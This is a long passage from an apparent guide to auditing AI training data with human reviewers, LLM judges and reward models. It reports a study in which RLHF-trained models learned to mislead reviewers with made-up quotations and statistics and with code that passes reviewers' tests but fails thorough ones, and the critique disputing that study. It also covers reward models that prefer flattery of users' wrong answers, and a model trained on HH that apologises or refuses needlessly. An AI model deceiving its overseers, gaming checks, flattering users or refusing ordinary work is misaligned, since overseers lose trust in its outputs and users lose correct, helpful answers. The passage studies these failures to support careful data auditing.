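In that check, "high quality" meant that an example had the right format and read fluently and naturally. The paper's reason was that instruction data should teach a model to follow instructions, not supply it with exact facts. A fluent but false answer could therefore count as high quality. Wang and colleagues' questions, which *REFINE-AF* (2025) reused for data from Llama 2 and Mistral models, do cover whether the output is correct. Results from the two kinds of check can't be compared, even though both are reported as "quality".

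### Errors that reviewers miss

Judging whether an answer is correct is also where human reviewers do worst. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told models to answer the same kinds of prompt in different styles, including a cautious one and an assertive one. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each response. The researchers carefully checked a subset of the responses themselves. Leaving out refusals, these are the shares of responses in which each group found a factual error:

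| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, while the researchers found the most errors there. The researchers checked only about 60 responses in each style, so their ranking of the styles is uncertain, and they acknowledge that their labels were not strictly unbiased. But the gap between the two groups on assertive text is far too large to be due to chance.

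The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of responses and typically more than £13 an hour, which implies they usually spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time they had to look for several types of error in both responses.

Hosking and colleagues also found that general impressions affected specific judgments. As an attention check, they sometimes showed crowdworkers responses that a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant but also marked more factual errors in them, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. Separate crowdworkers gave overall quality scores, and factual errors lowered those scores much less than refusals did. This matters for preference data because crowdworkers who pick the better of two responses make the same kind of overall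 judgment.

The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, and they reported an overwhelming mental load.

Training on human preferences might make this problem worse, because it rewards whatever people approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 7B. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the older of the two ways of training on preferences. In a reading task, reviewers had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right, and could see the passage and the model's argument for its answer. In a programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

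The researchers looked at questions that the model got wrong both before and after the training, and measured how often reviewers approved the wrong answer:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model made for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models became more convincing but hardly more accurate. In the reading task, they made up quotations and statistics that reviewers found persuasive. In the programming task, they wrote tangled code that passed the few tests the reviewers thought of but failed more thorough ones. The reviewers spent at least as much time on the trained models' answers, so they had not become lazier.

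Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique presented at the machine learning conference ICLR. They examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that 86 to 88% of the questions became impossible to answer. The reward models did not see the passages at all. A model trained this way can learn to sound convincing but not to answer correctly. The critics reran one of the three experiments with full passages and a newer Llama model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the reward increase while accuracy fell. They did not repeat the human review.

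The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary preference training teaches models to mislead people. It does not account for the reviewers' mistakes, because they approved 30 to 47% of the wrong answers in the table even before the training. The passages were about 5,000 tokens long, which takes roughly 15 minutes to read. The reviewers had three minutes, so they had to rely on the model's argument. An auditor who spends two minutes on a long example is in much the same position. Wen and colleagues conclude that a developer who spot-checks a few outputs can be misled just as their reviewers were.

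### Reviewers who lean on a model

LLM judges often explain their verdicts, and an auditor may be tempted to read the explanation before deciding. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how explanations affect people who can't check an answer themselves. They showed high-school graduates a model's answers to hard mathematics and science questions. Half of the answers were wrong.

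When participants saw only the answer, they accepted about 61% of the right answers and 53% of the wrong ones. When they also saw a model-written argument for the answer, they accepted 75% and 58%. When they saw arguments for and against, they accepted 68% and 47%. Each version had only 25 participants judging eight answers each, so the differences on wrong answers could easily be due to chance. Still, asking a judge for arguments on both sides takes little effort and looks like the safer choice.

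Seeing a suggested label has a clearer effect on the labels people choose. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowdworkers sorted quotations from community discussions into themes. Some worked alone, and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B. The suggestions did not make people faster, but most groups that saw them felt more confident, and their labels moved strongly toward the model's. The models appeared to perform much better when graded against these labels than against independent ones.

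Corrections for a judge's mistakes depend on comparing its verdicts with people's. If those people have already seen the judge's verdicts, the judge will seem more accurate than it is, and the corrected fault rate will keep part of the judge's bias. The themes in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment were a matter of interpretation, and people may be harder to sway about a date or a sum. But it is easy to hide the judge's verdict until the reviewer has decided, and the results suggest that this should be routine.

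Hiding a model's verdict from human reviewers doesn't make their judgments independent if they secretly ask another model. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarize research abstracts. They estimated that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystrokes and a classifier trained to recognize model-written text.

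*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) repeated the task on Prolific, a crowdwork site popular with researchers, and estimated model use at about a third. In a second experiment, asking workers not to use a model and showing the abstract as an image, so they couldn't copy the text, reduced model use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Asking workers afterwards whether they had used a model was unreliable. Of 31 workers for whom there was strong evidence of model use, such as text left over from the ChatGPT website, only 11 admitted it.

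Both experiments involved writing, where a model saves the most effort. Picking the better of two responses takes only a click, so fewer workers may use a model for it. But models have become far better and easier to use since 2023.

More recent evidence suggests that the problem has persisted. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Forty-four of the 100 had noticed answers written by language models. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had. They mostly relied on writing style and suspiciously fast completion, so they will have missed some cases and perhaps accused some honest workers. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants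 on Prolific said they used language models to answer open-ended questions.

Researchers have responded with stricter controls. For *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), the researchers told annotators not to use AI, blocked known AI browser agents, and flagged anyone who copied the text. They also included three attention checks in every 30 posts and discarded the work of annotators who failed two. They acknowledge that no such protocol can completely rule out AI use.

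Crowdworkers labelled HH before ChatGPT existed, so model-generated labels are unlikely to have affected it much. An auditor who buys crowd labels now may be paying human prices for some labels that came from a model. If those labels agree with an LLM judge, part of the agreement may be between two models. Auditors who read the data themselves, as Chehbouni and colleagues did, avoid this problem but can cover less of it.

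### Faults nobody had listed

Human readers miss many of the errors they are checking for, but they also notice unexpected problems. Chehbouni and colleagues kept finding chosen responses that were useless but not harmful, so they added a category for them, which made up 44.5% of the chosen responses. A judge asked only whether each response was harmful could have passed all of these.

These responses also seem to have affected the models trained on them. A version of GPT-2 that the auditors trained on all of HH used "sorry" in 20% of its outputs, compared with 0.1% for a version trained only on the helpful part. Some of these outputs were refusals, but others were apologies for not understanding a clear question. The auditors think the model probably learned this from the unhelpful chosen responses.

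The critique of Wen and colleagues' experiment also began by chance. Chandna and colleagues wanted to build on the work, and while rerunning its code they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, in about 98% of answers. Wen and colleagues had not known that their own released starting model answered B 88.5% of the time. Chandna and colleagues found the shortened passages while trying to explain the pattern. As with the "yes" answers about images, the problem was visible only when somebody looked at many answers together.

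Models can help with this kind of open-ended reading. Two researchers on Velutharambath's team independently read 127 written comments from their survey and combined their notes into 26 themes. They also asked Qwen3.5 27B to list themes. The model found most of the same themes and two that the researchers had missed, but it also produced many near-duplicates that they had to sort out by hand.

Chehbouni and colleagues read 400 conversations to draw up their three categories. A kind of fault that affects one conversation in 1,000 would probably not appear among those 400. If it turned up later among the 4,200, a reader would have had to put it into one of the existing categories.

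## Scoring every example with a judge or a reward model

To rate a whole dataset with an LLM judge, an auditor needs a rating prompt, a scale, and a program that extracts the ratings. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), an early example, used ChatGPT to score each of Alpaca's 52,002 examples with the same prompt. ChatGPT had to rate the accuracy of the response from 0 to 5, give the score on the first line, and then explain it. Putting the score first made it easy to extract, but a language model writes its output in order, so the explanation could not influence the score. Many later judges reason first and give their verdict last.

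ChatGPT gave 9,229 Alpaca examples a score of at least 4.5, and the researchers trained on those. If every example below that cut-off counted as faulty, the fault rate would be 82%. They also tried a cut-off of 4.0, which about 39,000 examples passed, and which would make the fault rate 25%. Neither figure is a good estimate of how many responses are wrong, because nobody compared the scores with a careful check of the same examples.

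The researchers used the same 4.5 cut-off on Dolly, a set of 15,000 examples written by people at the software company Databricks. Only 2,996 passed, so ChatGPT rejected 80% of them, about the same share as for Alpaca. Both datasets may be poor, but ChatGPT may also rarely give more than a 4.

The human study in *AlpaGasus* tested the trained models, not the ratings. Three people compared answers to 160 prompts. The model trained on the selected examples won 63 times, tied 64 and lost 33 against a model trained on all of Alpaca. This is evidence that the ratings are useful for curation, but not that the rejected examples were faulty.

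### Rating two million examples

Djuhera and colleagues did the same kind of rating on a much larger scale, with Tulu-3-SFT-Mix and SmolTalk. They used Magpie, a set of rating prompts and programs that labels one attribute at a time. Llama-3.3-70B rated the quality of each user prompt on a five-point scale from "very poor" to "excellent", based on how clear, specific and well structured it was. Other rating prompts covered attributes such as task type and difficulty. A separate model, Llama Guard 2, labelled each example as safe or unsafe.

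The judge had to answer in JSON, a format that programs can read, and it often made small mistakes such as leaving out a quotation mark or adding a bracket. Djuhera and colleagues added a sample answer to the rating prompts and wrote a more tolerant parser that repaired most of these mistakes. They also changed Magpie to read whole conversations instead of only the first exchange. They still lost 27,562 examples (2.9%) from Tulu-3-SFT-Mix and about 2% of SmolTalk.

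Losing 3% of a dataset to scoring failures hardly affects an estimate that 10% of it is poor, but it could matter a lot for rare faults. If 0.1% of the examples are faulty, all of them could be among the missing 3%. This is plausible because very long or strange examples are more likely to cause scoring to fail. An auditor should therefore read some of the unscored examples by hand.

These are the ratings of the prompts:

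| Rating | Tulu-3-SFT-Mix | SmolTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 62.8% | 61.2% |
| Good | 20.3% | 23.8% |
| Average | 5.8% | 6.4% |
| Poor | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Very poor | 5.0% | 4.6% |

The judge rated more than 80% of the prompts in each dataset good or excellent, and about 10% poor or very poor. The counts behind the SmolTalk column add up to only about 307,000, although the judge labelled 1.02 million examples. The percentages may still hold for the whole dataset if those 307,000 are representative.

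The ratings in the table cover only the prompts, so a clear question with a false answer could be rated excellent. The judge also gave some low ratings for things that most people wouldn't call faults. It marked down one role-playing prompt partly because the user misspelled "Johnny". Another low-rated conversation began with a vague request, but the user clarified it in the next few messages and got a good answer. In Tulu-3-SFT-Mix, 26.5% of multi-turn conversations have a poor or very poor prompt, compared with 10% of single-turn examples. Cases like these may explain part of the difference.

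The judge scored responses in multi-turn conversations from 0 to 5. Nearly 90% got a 5 in both datasets, and only about 2% got a 3 or less. The responses may have been that good, but when almost all of them get the top score, the scores are of little use for telling good responses from mediocre ones.

Djuhera and colleagues did not compare any of these ratings with human labels in the paper or its appendices. The judge's sensitivity and specificity are therefore unknown, so nobody can correct the 10% figure for the judge's mistakes.

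Djuhera and colleagues compared two judges on 30,000 examples from each dataset, and Qwen2-72B rated far more prompts as excellent than Llama did. They treated this as a bias in Qwen and chose Llama, partly because its ratings were more spread out and partly because Magpie's developers had built it around Llama models. But a wider spread isn't evidence of accuracy. If most of the prompts really are excellent, Qwen may be the better judge. Without human labels, the comparison only shows that the result depends heavily on the choice of judge.

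The safety labels have a similar problem. Llama Guard 2 flagged 2.6% of Tulu-3-SFT-Mix and 0.9% of SmolTalk. The paper describes two of the flagged examples, a response with medical advice and a request for help programming a casino game. Djuhera and colleagues concluded that most of the flags were due to oversensitivity. That is plausible, because a grader with a specificity of 99% would flag about 1% of a dataset that had no harmful examples. Reading 100 randomly chosen flagged examples would have given a rough estimate of how many were harmful.

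### Choosing training data by rating

Djuhera and colleagues then used the ratings to build a new dataset. They started with a sample of about 100,000 examples from each source and kept only those with an excellent prompt and a high response score. This left about 80,000 examples, which they called TuluTalk-80k. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on each sample and on TuluTalk-80k, and averaged its scores on 14 benchmarks. TuluTalk-80k scored 48.33, above the Tulu sample (48.07) but below the SmolTalk sample (48.88), so picking the highest-rated examples from both sources worked less well than using the SmolTalk sample alone.

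The main suspected cause was the mix of tasks. The judge had rated 96% of the mathematics prompts in Tulu-3-SFT-Mix as excellent, but only 34% of the prompts that ask for information. Selecting on the rating therefore cut information-seeking examples to 12% of the mix, from 25% in the Tulu sample and 20% in the SmolTalk sample. A mathematics problem usually contains everything needed to solve it, while people looking for information often type something short and casual, so the rating partly measured the type of task. An auditor who compared two datasets by their average rating could easily prefer the one with more mathematics.

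Adding back about 3,000 examples with slightly lower ratings, from the types of task that had lost the most, raised the average to 48.55. This was still below SmolTalk. Djuhera and colleagues then applied the improved recipe to the full datasets:

| Training data | Examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-SFT-Mix | 939,000 | 50.32 |
| SmolTalk | 1.04 million | 51.38 |
| Both combined | 1.98 million | 50.74 |
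| TuluTalk | 808,000 | 51.62 |

TuluTalk's lead over SmolTalk is only 0.24 points, and the paper gives no error bars. After a further round of preference training with DPO, the lead was 0.12 points. The main results table also mistakenly shows identical rows for two benchmarks, GPQA and MuSR. The published averages are correct if calculated with the different GPQA scores in an appendix, so the mistake didn't create the lead. The safest conclusion is that TuluTalk did about as well as SmolTalk with fewer examples.

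### What a reward model's score means

Developers train most reward models with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives the probability that people will prefer response y₁ to response y₂ for the same prompt x:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = e^r(x, y₁) / (e^r(x, y₁) + e^r(x, y₂))

Dividing the top and bottom by e^r(x, y₁) turns this into 1/(1 + e^−Δ), where Δ is the difference between the two scores. This is the formula that Bai and colleagues used for HH. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the corresponding training loss for one preference pair:

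loss = log(1 + e^−gap)

The loss is 0.13 for a reward gap of 2, 0.69 for a gap of zero, and 2.13 for a gap of −2. Training adjusts the model to minimize the total loss, so it raises the rewards of chosen responses and lowers those of rejected ones.

Adding the same amount to both responses' scores changes neither the probability nor the loss, so training does not determine what score a good response should get.

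This is why a reward model can't reliably detect that both responses in a pair are bad. If the two responses date the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1990 and 1961, and the 1990 response is labeled as better, a good reward model will probably score it higher too, so the pair will pass. Even a perfect reward model would pass the HH pairs in which a harmful response was labeled as better than a worse one.

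Instruction data have only one response per prompt, so there is no gap to compute. Magpie instead has another model answer the same prompt and subtracts this reference answer's score from the original response's score. Any part of the score that depends only on the prompt then cancels out. Djuhera and colleagues scored their single-turn examples this way, with a reward model based on Llama 3 8B. In Tulu-3-SFT-Mix, most of the differences were between −6 and +6, with a peak between +1 and +2. The typical response therefore scored slightly higher than the reference answer, but this doesn't mean that either was correct.

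Most responses to "very poor" prompts scored between −11 and −7, while most responses to "excellent" prompts scored between +1 and +5. Djuhera and colleagues concluded that unclear prompts lead to bad responses. That may be true, but the reference model answered the same unclear prompts. Another possible explanation is that Tulu-3-SFT-Mix includes about 90,000 examples from FLAN, an older research collection in which many answers are only a word or two long. A reward model may score such an answer low even when it is correct.

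### Reward models trained on the data they check

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, checked the labels in HH without an outside grader. They trained ten reward models on HH itself, each with the examples in a different order, and averaged the ten reward gaps (chosen minus rejected) for each pair. The average was negative for about 25% of the pairs, even though all ten models had trained on those labels.

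Some of these labels look clearly wrong. When a user asked how to study efficiently for a test, the chosen response was "That's a tough one" and the rejected one gave several useful strategies. The average gap for that pair was −5.86. At the other extreme, in a pair with a gap of 9.16, the chosen response refused to give a singer's home address and the rejected one supplied it. In a pair with a gap close to zero, both responses asked the user almost the same question about a running plan.

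To test the gaps, the researchers had GPT-4 label HH pairs that they had held back from training. They sorted these pairs by average gap and divided them into groups of 500:

| Group | GPT-4 agreed with the original label |
|---|---|
| Lowest gaps | 16.4% |
| Gaps near zero | 54.4% |
| Highest gaps | 95.6% |

The gaps clearly help identify wrong labels, but they don't show that 25% of HH's labels are wrong. When the gap was near zero, GPT-4 agreed with the label about half the time, so many of the slightly negative pairs are probably close calls. Even among the 500 most suspicious pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the original label in about one case in six.

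Wang, Zheng and colleagues also flipped the labels of the 20% of training pairs with the lowest gaps. A reward model trained on these pairs did worse than chance with the original labels and much better with the flipped ones, though flipping them all must also have made some correct labels wrong.

An ensemble trained this way is best at finding isolated mistakes, because they contradict what the models have learned from the other pairs. It is bad at finding mistakes that follow a pattern. Suppose the crowdworkers usually preferred confident errors to cautious true statements. All ten models would learn that preference, since they trained on the same labels, and the few labels that favored the truth would look wrong.

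Reward models trained on other data can avoid this problem, but an auditor has to check that the data really are different. HH and UltraFeedback have been public for years, so an "outside" reward model may have trained on the pairs it is checking. Such overlaps do happen. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the makers of the popular Skywork reward models removed 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with prompts in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, leaving about 80,000.

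According to the same paper, a much larger reward model from the company INF Tech shares some training data with one of the Skywork models. If a committee includes both, their two votes are weaker evidence than two independent votes.

### How accurate current graders are

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to be harder than the original RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished ones from real users. In most of the benchmark, each prompt comes with one correct response and three wrong ones, and the grader has to score the correct one highest. Guessing would give 25%. These are some of their results, in percent:

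| Grader | Average | Facts | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (LLM judge) | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 (LLM judge) | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 (reward model) | 75.3 | 76.7 | 37.5 | 67.2 | 96.9 |

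The average also includes tests of whether responses stay on topic and tests where questions have several correct answers. The best grader was a reward model with only eight billion parameters, and it still led the public ranking when Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested it in *One Bias After Another*. The judges in the table date from 2025. Newer general models are much better at mathematics, so current judges may not make the same mistakes.

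Graders were surprisingly bad at checking precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u", which a short program can check perfectly. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lets the judge look up reference answers and checklists and run code while it grades, and reports that this worked better than ordinary judging.

There are two reasons not to read the benchmark scores as accuracy in an audit. First, the grader compares several responses to the same prompt, which is easier than deciding whether a single response is acceptable. Second, some of the benchmark's correctness labels come from models. For the factual questions, Malik and colleagues had two language models judge each response and kept the label if both agreed, with spot checks by people. A grader that caught an error both models had missed would lose points.

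Another benchmark, RM-Bench, tests whether a grader prefers the correct response regardless of style. According to *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), it combines deliberately inserted errors with responses restyled to look more polished. On its hard questions, the wrong response looks better than the right one. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists scores for many reward models on these questions, where guessing would give 50%. Three older models scored between 42% and 49%, so they preferred the better-looking wrong response more often than the right one. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 86.5%, and a version of it trained on 40 million preference pairs scored 93.5%.

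This is a large improvement, but not every new reward model achieves it. In the same Skywork series, a Qwen3-based model of the same size scored 70.1%, and the smallest model scored 54.8%. An auditor who picks a small model to save money may get one that barely beats chance on these questions.

### Order and length

LLM judges that compare two responses are often sensitive to their order. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), swapping the responses changed one judge's verdict on 21.9% of the pairs. A reward model's verdict changed on only 0.2%, because it scores each response separately.

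A judge like this can seriously distort an audit of preference labels. If its verdict on those 21.9% of pairs depends only on the order of the responses, and that order is random, it will contradict the label in about half of them, so around 11% of all labels would look wrong even if every label were correct. Randomizing the order, as Yeh and Li did, prevents a systematic tilt toward "chosen" or "rejected" but doesn't remove these false flags. Running the judge in both orders and treating a changed verdict as a tie is better, although it doubles the number of judge calls. Judges can also change their verdict on an identical prompt, so some examples are worth rating twice.

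Reward models are also sensitive to the order of options in a multiple-choice question. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including the leading one, and found that results varied by 2 to 28% when they moved the correct option to different positions.

The best-known weakness of reward models is a preference for long responses. Fein and colleagues tested this with school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer of about 170 words, a wrong answer of about 180, and a padded correct answer of about 480. If a reward model scored only correctness, the short and padded correct answers would outscore the wrong one equally often.

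An older model chose correctly about half the time when the answers were of similar length, but strongly preferred the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models chose the wrong answer more often when the correct one was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. An auditor therefore has to test whether a reward model favors or penalizes length.

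Some preference for length is also reasonable, because longer responses often contain more information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that reward rises with length up to roughly 100 tokens and then levels off. If an auditor removed this relationship entirely, the reward model might no longer give lower scores to responses that are too short to be useful.

### Tone, caution and flattery

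Style strongly affects LLM judges too. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024), four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic gave an overall verdict on models' answers and separate verdicts on five criteria. The researchers then compared the scores that different models received:

| Criterion | Average correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
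| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The correlations are between models' average scores, so they don't show how the judges decided on single responses. The judge also gave all the verdicts together, so an overall impression may have influenced its style rating, just as off-topic answers made Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers see more factual errors.

A second experiment is more direct. Feuer and colleagues changed one model's responses in a single way and measured how far its score fell. Changing one important fact in each response by hand lowered the score by 13%. Making the responses as short as possible lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, and current judges are much better at detecting factual errors. But the experiment can't separate errors that the judge missed from errors that it detected but penalized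 only lightly. An auditor who wants to know how many responses are false should ask the judge only whether each response is false, since an overall rating also reflects other qualities.

Reward models also give lower scores to hedged answers. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, and the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the one without the hedge. Human crowdworkers make a similar mistake when they overlook errors in assertive text. If a reward model and a crowdworker both prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, their agreement is weak evidence that the confident answer is right.

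To test flattery, Fein and colleagues added a wrong answer to the user's message, as if the user believed it. They used only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without the suggestion. These are the shares of questions on which each model then preferred the user's wrong answer:

| Reward model | Preferred the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 24% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 31% |
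| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 43% |
| Reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, based on Llama 3.1 8B | 58% |
| OpenAssistant's older model, based on DeBERTa | 63% |

The model that led RewardBench 2 favored the user's mistaken view on almost a third of these questions. In an audit, it might pass a "chosen" response that repeats a user's misconception and flag the label if the chosen response corrects it. The test used questions with definite answers, so the rate could be quite different for opinions or advice.

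Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases without retraining the reward models. For length, they averaged the model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a response, separately for padded and concise correct answers. The difference between the two averages is a direction that roughly represents padding. They removed that direction from the activations before the model computed its score. The same method worked for caution and, in most of the models, for position. With all three corrections, the models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

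Correcting for flattery didn't work, because any correction that made the models agree less with users who were wrong also made them agree less with users who were right, or caused some other problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites related evidence that reward models represent flattery and length in almost the same way internally, and that a model trained to exploit one of these biases also exploits the other more. An auditor who corrects for length should therefore check whether the reward model still favors agreeing with users who are wrong.

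## Checking the same examples with people and with models

A grader's verdicts are easier to interpret when people have labelled the same examples. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, combined both kinds of check on HH. They picked eight public reward models with good scores on the original RewardBench, had them score both responses in every pair, and counted how many of the eight agreed with each label:

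| Reward models that agreed with the label | Share of HH |
|---|---|
| None | 7.11% |
| One to three | 18.66% |
| Four to seven | 37.16% |
| All eight | 37.07% |

A committee of eight reward models flags 7% of HH when all eight must reject a label, and 26% when a majority is enough. The scores are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the voting rule.

The eight votes are far from independent. At least five of the reward models had trained on HH itself, at least six had trained on UltraFeedback, and seven started from Llama or Mistral models. A reward model that has trained on a wrong label is more likely to agree with it, so the committee probably missed some wrong labels. The reward models also varied in quality, with accuracy on RewardBench's hard chat questions ranging from 51 to 77%, where guessing would give 50%.

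### Relabelling 160 pairs

Three annotators then relabelled 160 of the pairs. The original crowdworkers had to pick one response, but these annotators could also answer "both good" or "both bad". They found the rejected response better in 25% of the pairs and both responses bad in another 25%.

Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters and corrects for chance, was 0.46. If each annotator used the four answers about as often as they appear in the final labels, chance agreement would be between 25% and 38%. Two annotators would then have given the same answer for roughly 60 to 66% of the pairs.

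Yeh and colleagues identified six reasons why a label can be unreliable. They also estimated how often each one explained two kinds of difficult pair, those on which their annotators disagreed and those that the annotators called "both bad":

| Reason | Example | Annotators disagreed | "Both bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | A user likes board games for dates and asks for other ideas. The chosen response offers to invent a game; the rejected one suggests dancing, hiking and cooking. | 2% | 0% |
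| Subjective question, too little context | One response recommends San Diego's zoo, the other its shops and craft beer. | 28% | 0% |
| Different criteria | One response asks about the user's budget, the other recommends a product immediately. | 29% | 25% |
| Different thresholds | Both responses barely help a user meet people in a new city. A strict annotator calls both bad, a lenient one slightly prefers one. | 37% | 0% |
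| Both harmful | Both responses give advice on robbing a neighbor's house. | 0% | 39% |
| Both false or irrelevant | Neither response understands the user's joke. | 4% | 36% |

When annotators disagreed with each other, the reason was usually that the labelling instructions left something unspecified, and almost never that the label was wrong. But mislabelling explained 64% of the cases studied where no reward model agreed with the label, so an auditor looking for wrong labels should start with those pairs.

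Even a unanimous committee didn't reliably identify mislabelled examples, since more than a third of those cases had a different explanation. There were at most 40 such cases, so the 64% has a margin of error of at least 15 points. Deciding what counts as mislabelling also takes judgment. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to organize a funeral after a friend has lost a relative. The chosen response says to contact a funeral service provider, and the rejected one suggests following the friend's wishes and offering to help. The annotators found the rejected response more respectful and called the label a mistake, but another reader could easily put that pair under "different criteria".

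### From the sample to the whole dataset

Whether the 25% figure means that a quarter of HH's labels are wrong depends on how Yeh and colleagues chose the 160 pairs, and two versions of the paper describe this differently. In the 2024 version, they drew 40 pairs from each of the four agreement groups, while the published version describes a random draw from each split of the dataset. The results tables match, so both versions seem to report the same annotations.

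If the 2024 description is right, this is a stratified sample. The pairs that no reward model agreed with make up 25% of the sample but only 7% of HH. Since HH has about 162,000 pairs, each sampled pair from that group represents about 290 pairs, while each one from the group with full agreement represents about 1,500. The share of HH in which the rejected response is better is then

0.0711a + 0.1866b + 0.3716c + 0.3707d

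where a, b, c and d are the shares in the four groups, from no agreement to full agreement. Because each group supplied 40 pairs, these four shares average 25%, which is 40 pairs in total.

If all 40 were in the group with no agreement, a would be 100% and the others zero, and the rate for HH would be 7%. If the 40 were spread evenly over the groups, the rate would be 25%. The rate could exceed 25% only if people found more wrong labels where the reward models accepted the label, but Yeh and colleagues found the opposite trend. The true rate is therefore roughly between 7% and 25%.

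A made-up but plausible split shows how much the weights matter. If the four groups contained 26, 10, 3 and 1 such pairs, their shares would be 65%, 25%, 7.5% and 2.5%, and the weighted rate would be 13%, with a margin of about 4 points.

The "both bad" figure is even less certain. Reward models compare two responses, so they may well agree with the label on a pair of bad ones. Because the trend in "both bad" pairs across the groups is unknown, 25% of the sample could correspond to anywhere from 7% to 37% of HH.

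If the published description is right, both 25% figures could be about right for the dataset. The one-sentence difference in the methods therefore leaves more uncertainty about HH's labels than the small sample does.

### Estimating a grader's errors without true labels

Human labels are expensive, so it would be useful to estimate a grader's mistakes without them. Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024) developed DS2 to do this in *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*. They had GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B each rate 300,000 instruction examples from five datasets, including Alpaca and Dolly. The models rated from 1 to 10, and the researchers merged ratings at each end of the scale to get a new one from 0 to 5. Llama and Mistral gave most examples a 3, while GPT-4o-mini spread its ratings more widely.

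DS2 describes each model's mistakes with a score transition matrix T, where

T(i, j) = the probability that the model gives score j when the true score is i

With scores from 0 to 5, this is a table of six rows and six columns. A perfect rater would have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. With only two scores, "sound" and "faulty", the diagonal contains the familiar specificity and sensitivity:

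| True quality | Grader says sound | Grader says faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Faulty | 0.20 | 0.80 |

To estimate T, DS2 turns each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. It then finds each example's two nearest neighbors and assumes that all three have the same true score and that the grader's errors on them are independent.

Suppose that 20% of a dataset is faulty and that the grader has the error rates in the table. These are the flag rates to expect:

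- One example: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24%
- An example and its nearest neighbor: 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 13.6%
- An example and both neighbors: 0.2 × 0.8³ + 0.8 × 0.1³ = 10.3%

An auditor can measure all three percentages by counting, without any true labels. The auditor can then solve three equations for the prevalence, the sensitivity and the rate of false flags, which again come out at 20%, 80% and 10%. The equations have a second solution, in which the grader's flags mean the opposite, so the auditor has to assume that the grader does better than chance. The same idea works for six scores, with more combinations to count.

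If the grader flagged examples at random, it would flag both an example and its neighbor 5.8% of the time (0.24²). The actual rate was 13.6%, so the grader responds to something neighboring examples share. DS2 interprets this as quality.

### When similar texts differ in quality

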